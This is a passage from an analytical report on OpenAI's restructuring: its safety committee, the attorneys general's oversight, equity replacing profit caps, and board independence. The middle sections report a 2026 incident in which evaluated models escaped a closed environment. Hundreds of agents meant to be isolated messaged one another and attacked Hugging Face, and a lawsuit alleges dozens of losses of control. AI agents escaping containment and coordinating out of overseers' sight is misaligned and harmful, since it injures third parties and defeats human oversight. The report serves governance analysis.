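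The safety committee can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, which is a broader power than most golden shares would give. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend every board meeting and receives the same information as the directors. The other members can sit on both boards.

California's attorney general gets information rather than a veto. If the foundation gives 21 days' notice that it will consent to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the change. To stop it, the attorney general would have to persuade a court. Senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and the company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. The agreement sets no fine for breaking these promises.

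### What replaced the profit caps

OpenAI had argued in May 2025 that capped profits made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many competitors. The restructuring removed the caps and gave the foundation 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest.

Whether the public gained depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Before the change, the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the ordinary equity, plus everything above the caps. OpenAI never disclosed the caps' total, so this report assumes $1 trillion for illustration.

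| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these figures, the foundation does better under the new arrangement unless payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion. It gave up most of any enormous windfall, which the caps were designed to capture, in exchange for much more money if OpenAI is very successful but payouts stay below that level.

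The foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would recover some of the windfall, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, as an option can for a new employee. But most of the foundation's wealth is in equity it already holds, which would lose value after a disaster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts that equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and the foundation's rights to more shares at $26.8 billion.

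Either way, the body that can halt a release now has a large financial stake in the company, unlike the alignment stewards Weiss describes. As board members of a charity, its directors may not take a share of its earnings (Fortune, 2026), but a long delay to a release could leave them with less money to give away.

### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which OpenAI's directors testified under oath. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claim, which Tabios puts at $150 billion, and the verdict did not change the agreements with the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The committee had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. Kolter said nobody had resisted.

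This is more than anyone has shown for Anthropic's trust. But Kolter doesn't say when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what OpenAI lost by them. Some may predate the restructuring, since the committee already existed. A company might accept a short delay without complaint because it respects the committee or because it loses little by waiting.

A much harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They realized OpenAI's models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

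The committee's power to halt a release didn't help, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee also oversees development and can require other precautions, but it could use those powers only if someone told it about the warning signs. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone did. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to run its grants. Part-time directors can hardly monitor thousands of test runs by themselves. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

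California responded under a different law. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI for unfair and unlawful business practices. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little beyond public information. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

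If it is, a year of regular meetings didn't give California the information it wanted. The suit also suggests that a state can act even when no charity is involved, because any company doing business in California can face a claim under the same law. Such a claim usually comes after the harm, but the safety committee can act before it.

By September 2026 nobody had amended the company's charter or, as far as the public knew, proposed a change that required notice to California. The company had not yet issued its first annual report on its mission.

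### Real oversight or replaceable promises?

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would prioritize safety (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement in 2025 and "a major loss for the public" in 2026. These judgements are compatible because the first compares the outcome with OpenAI's original plan and the second compares it with OpenAI's previous structure.

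Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision, and the nonprofit managed the business directly and had sole authority to govern AGI. Those terms now apply only to safety and security. OpenAI also agreed to publish its charter of principles, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. That promise probably isn't legally binding, because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

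Despite this loss, the attorneys general now have scheduled meetings and specific promises to check. Previously, they had a broad power that they seldom had occasion to use. They may supervise OpenAI more in practice under the new terms, but only if they want to. Both are elected, and a future California attorney general could agree to end the state's agreement with OpenAI. Delaware's separate terms would make it harder for OpenAI to escape supervision altogether.

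Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, likewise argues that leading AI companies all eventually resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, whatever their structure. Kolter's two delays and the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 are evidence against the strongest version of this claim.

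The overlap between the two boards is a better reason for doubt. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to discipline the company's directors are those same directors. Only Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the agreement's one-year deadline for a second such director, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*.

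Before Christiano joined, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would protect the foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

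Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If most directors agree, the foundation will leave safety to the company it is supposed to check, and it can do so without breaking any term a court could easily enforce.

### What another company could copy

A Delaware startup could adopt almost all of this wording voluntarily. It could create a class of stock that appoints directors, bar those directors from weighing profit in safety decisions, and let a committee outside the company stop a release. It could also improve on OpenAI's version by keeping the two boards separate, defining what counts as a safety decision, and paying for the committee's staff in advance.

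Investors might mind such terms less than founders fear. SoftBank made its second payment two months after OpenAI accepted the terms, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. This shows only that investors will tolerate such terms at a company they badly want to own, perhaps because they don't expect the terms to cost them much.

The attorneys general could demand concessions because OpenAI wanted to take something valuable from a charity. A startup with no charity behind it wouldn't need to ask them, so they wouldn't have the same bargaining power over it. Founders could create a weaker version of that power by giving a golden share to a charity at the start, while they still own the whole company. The state would then supervise how the charity used its veto, but it could enforce only the powers the founders had chosen to give the charity. Founders who didn't care about safety would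 have no reason to give it any.
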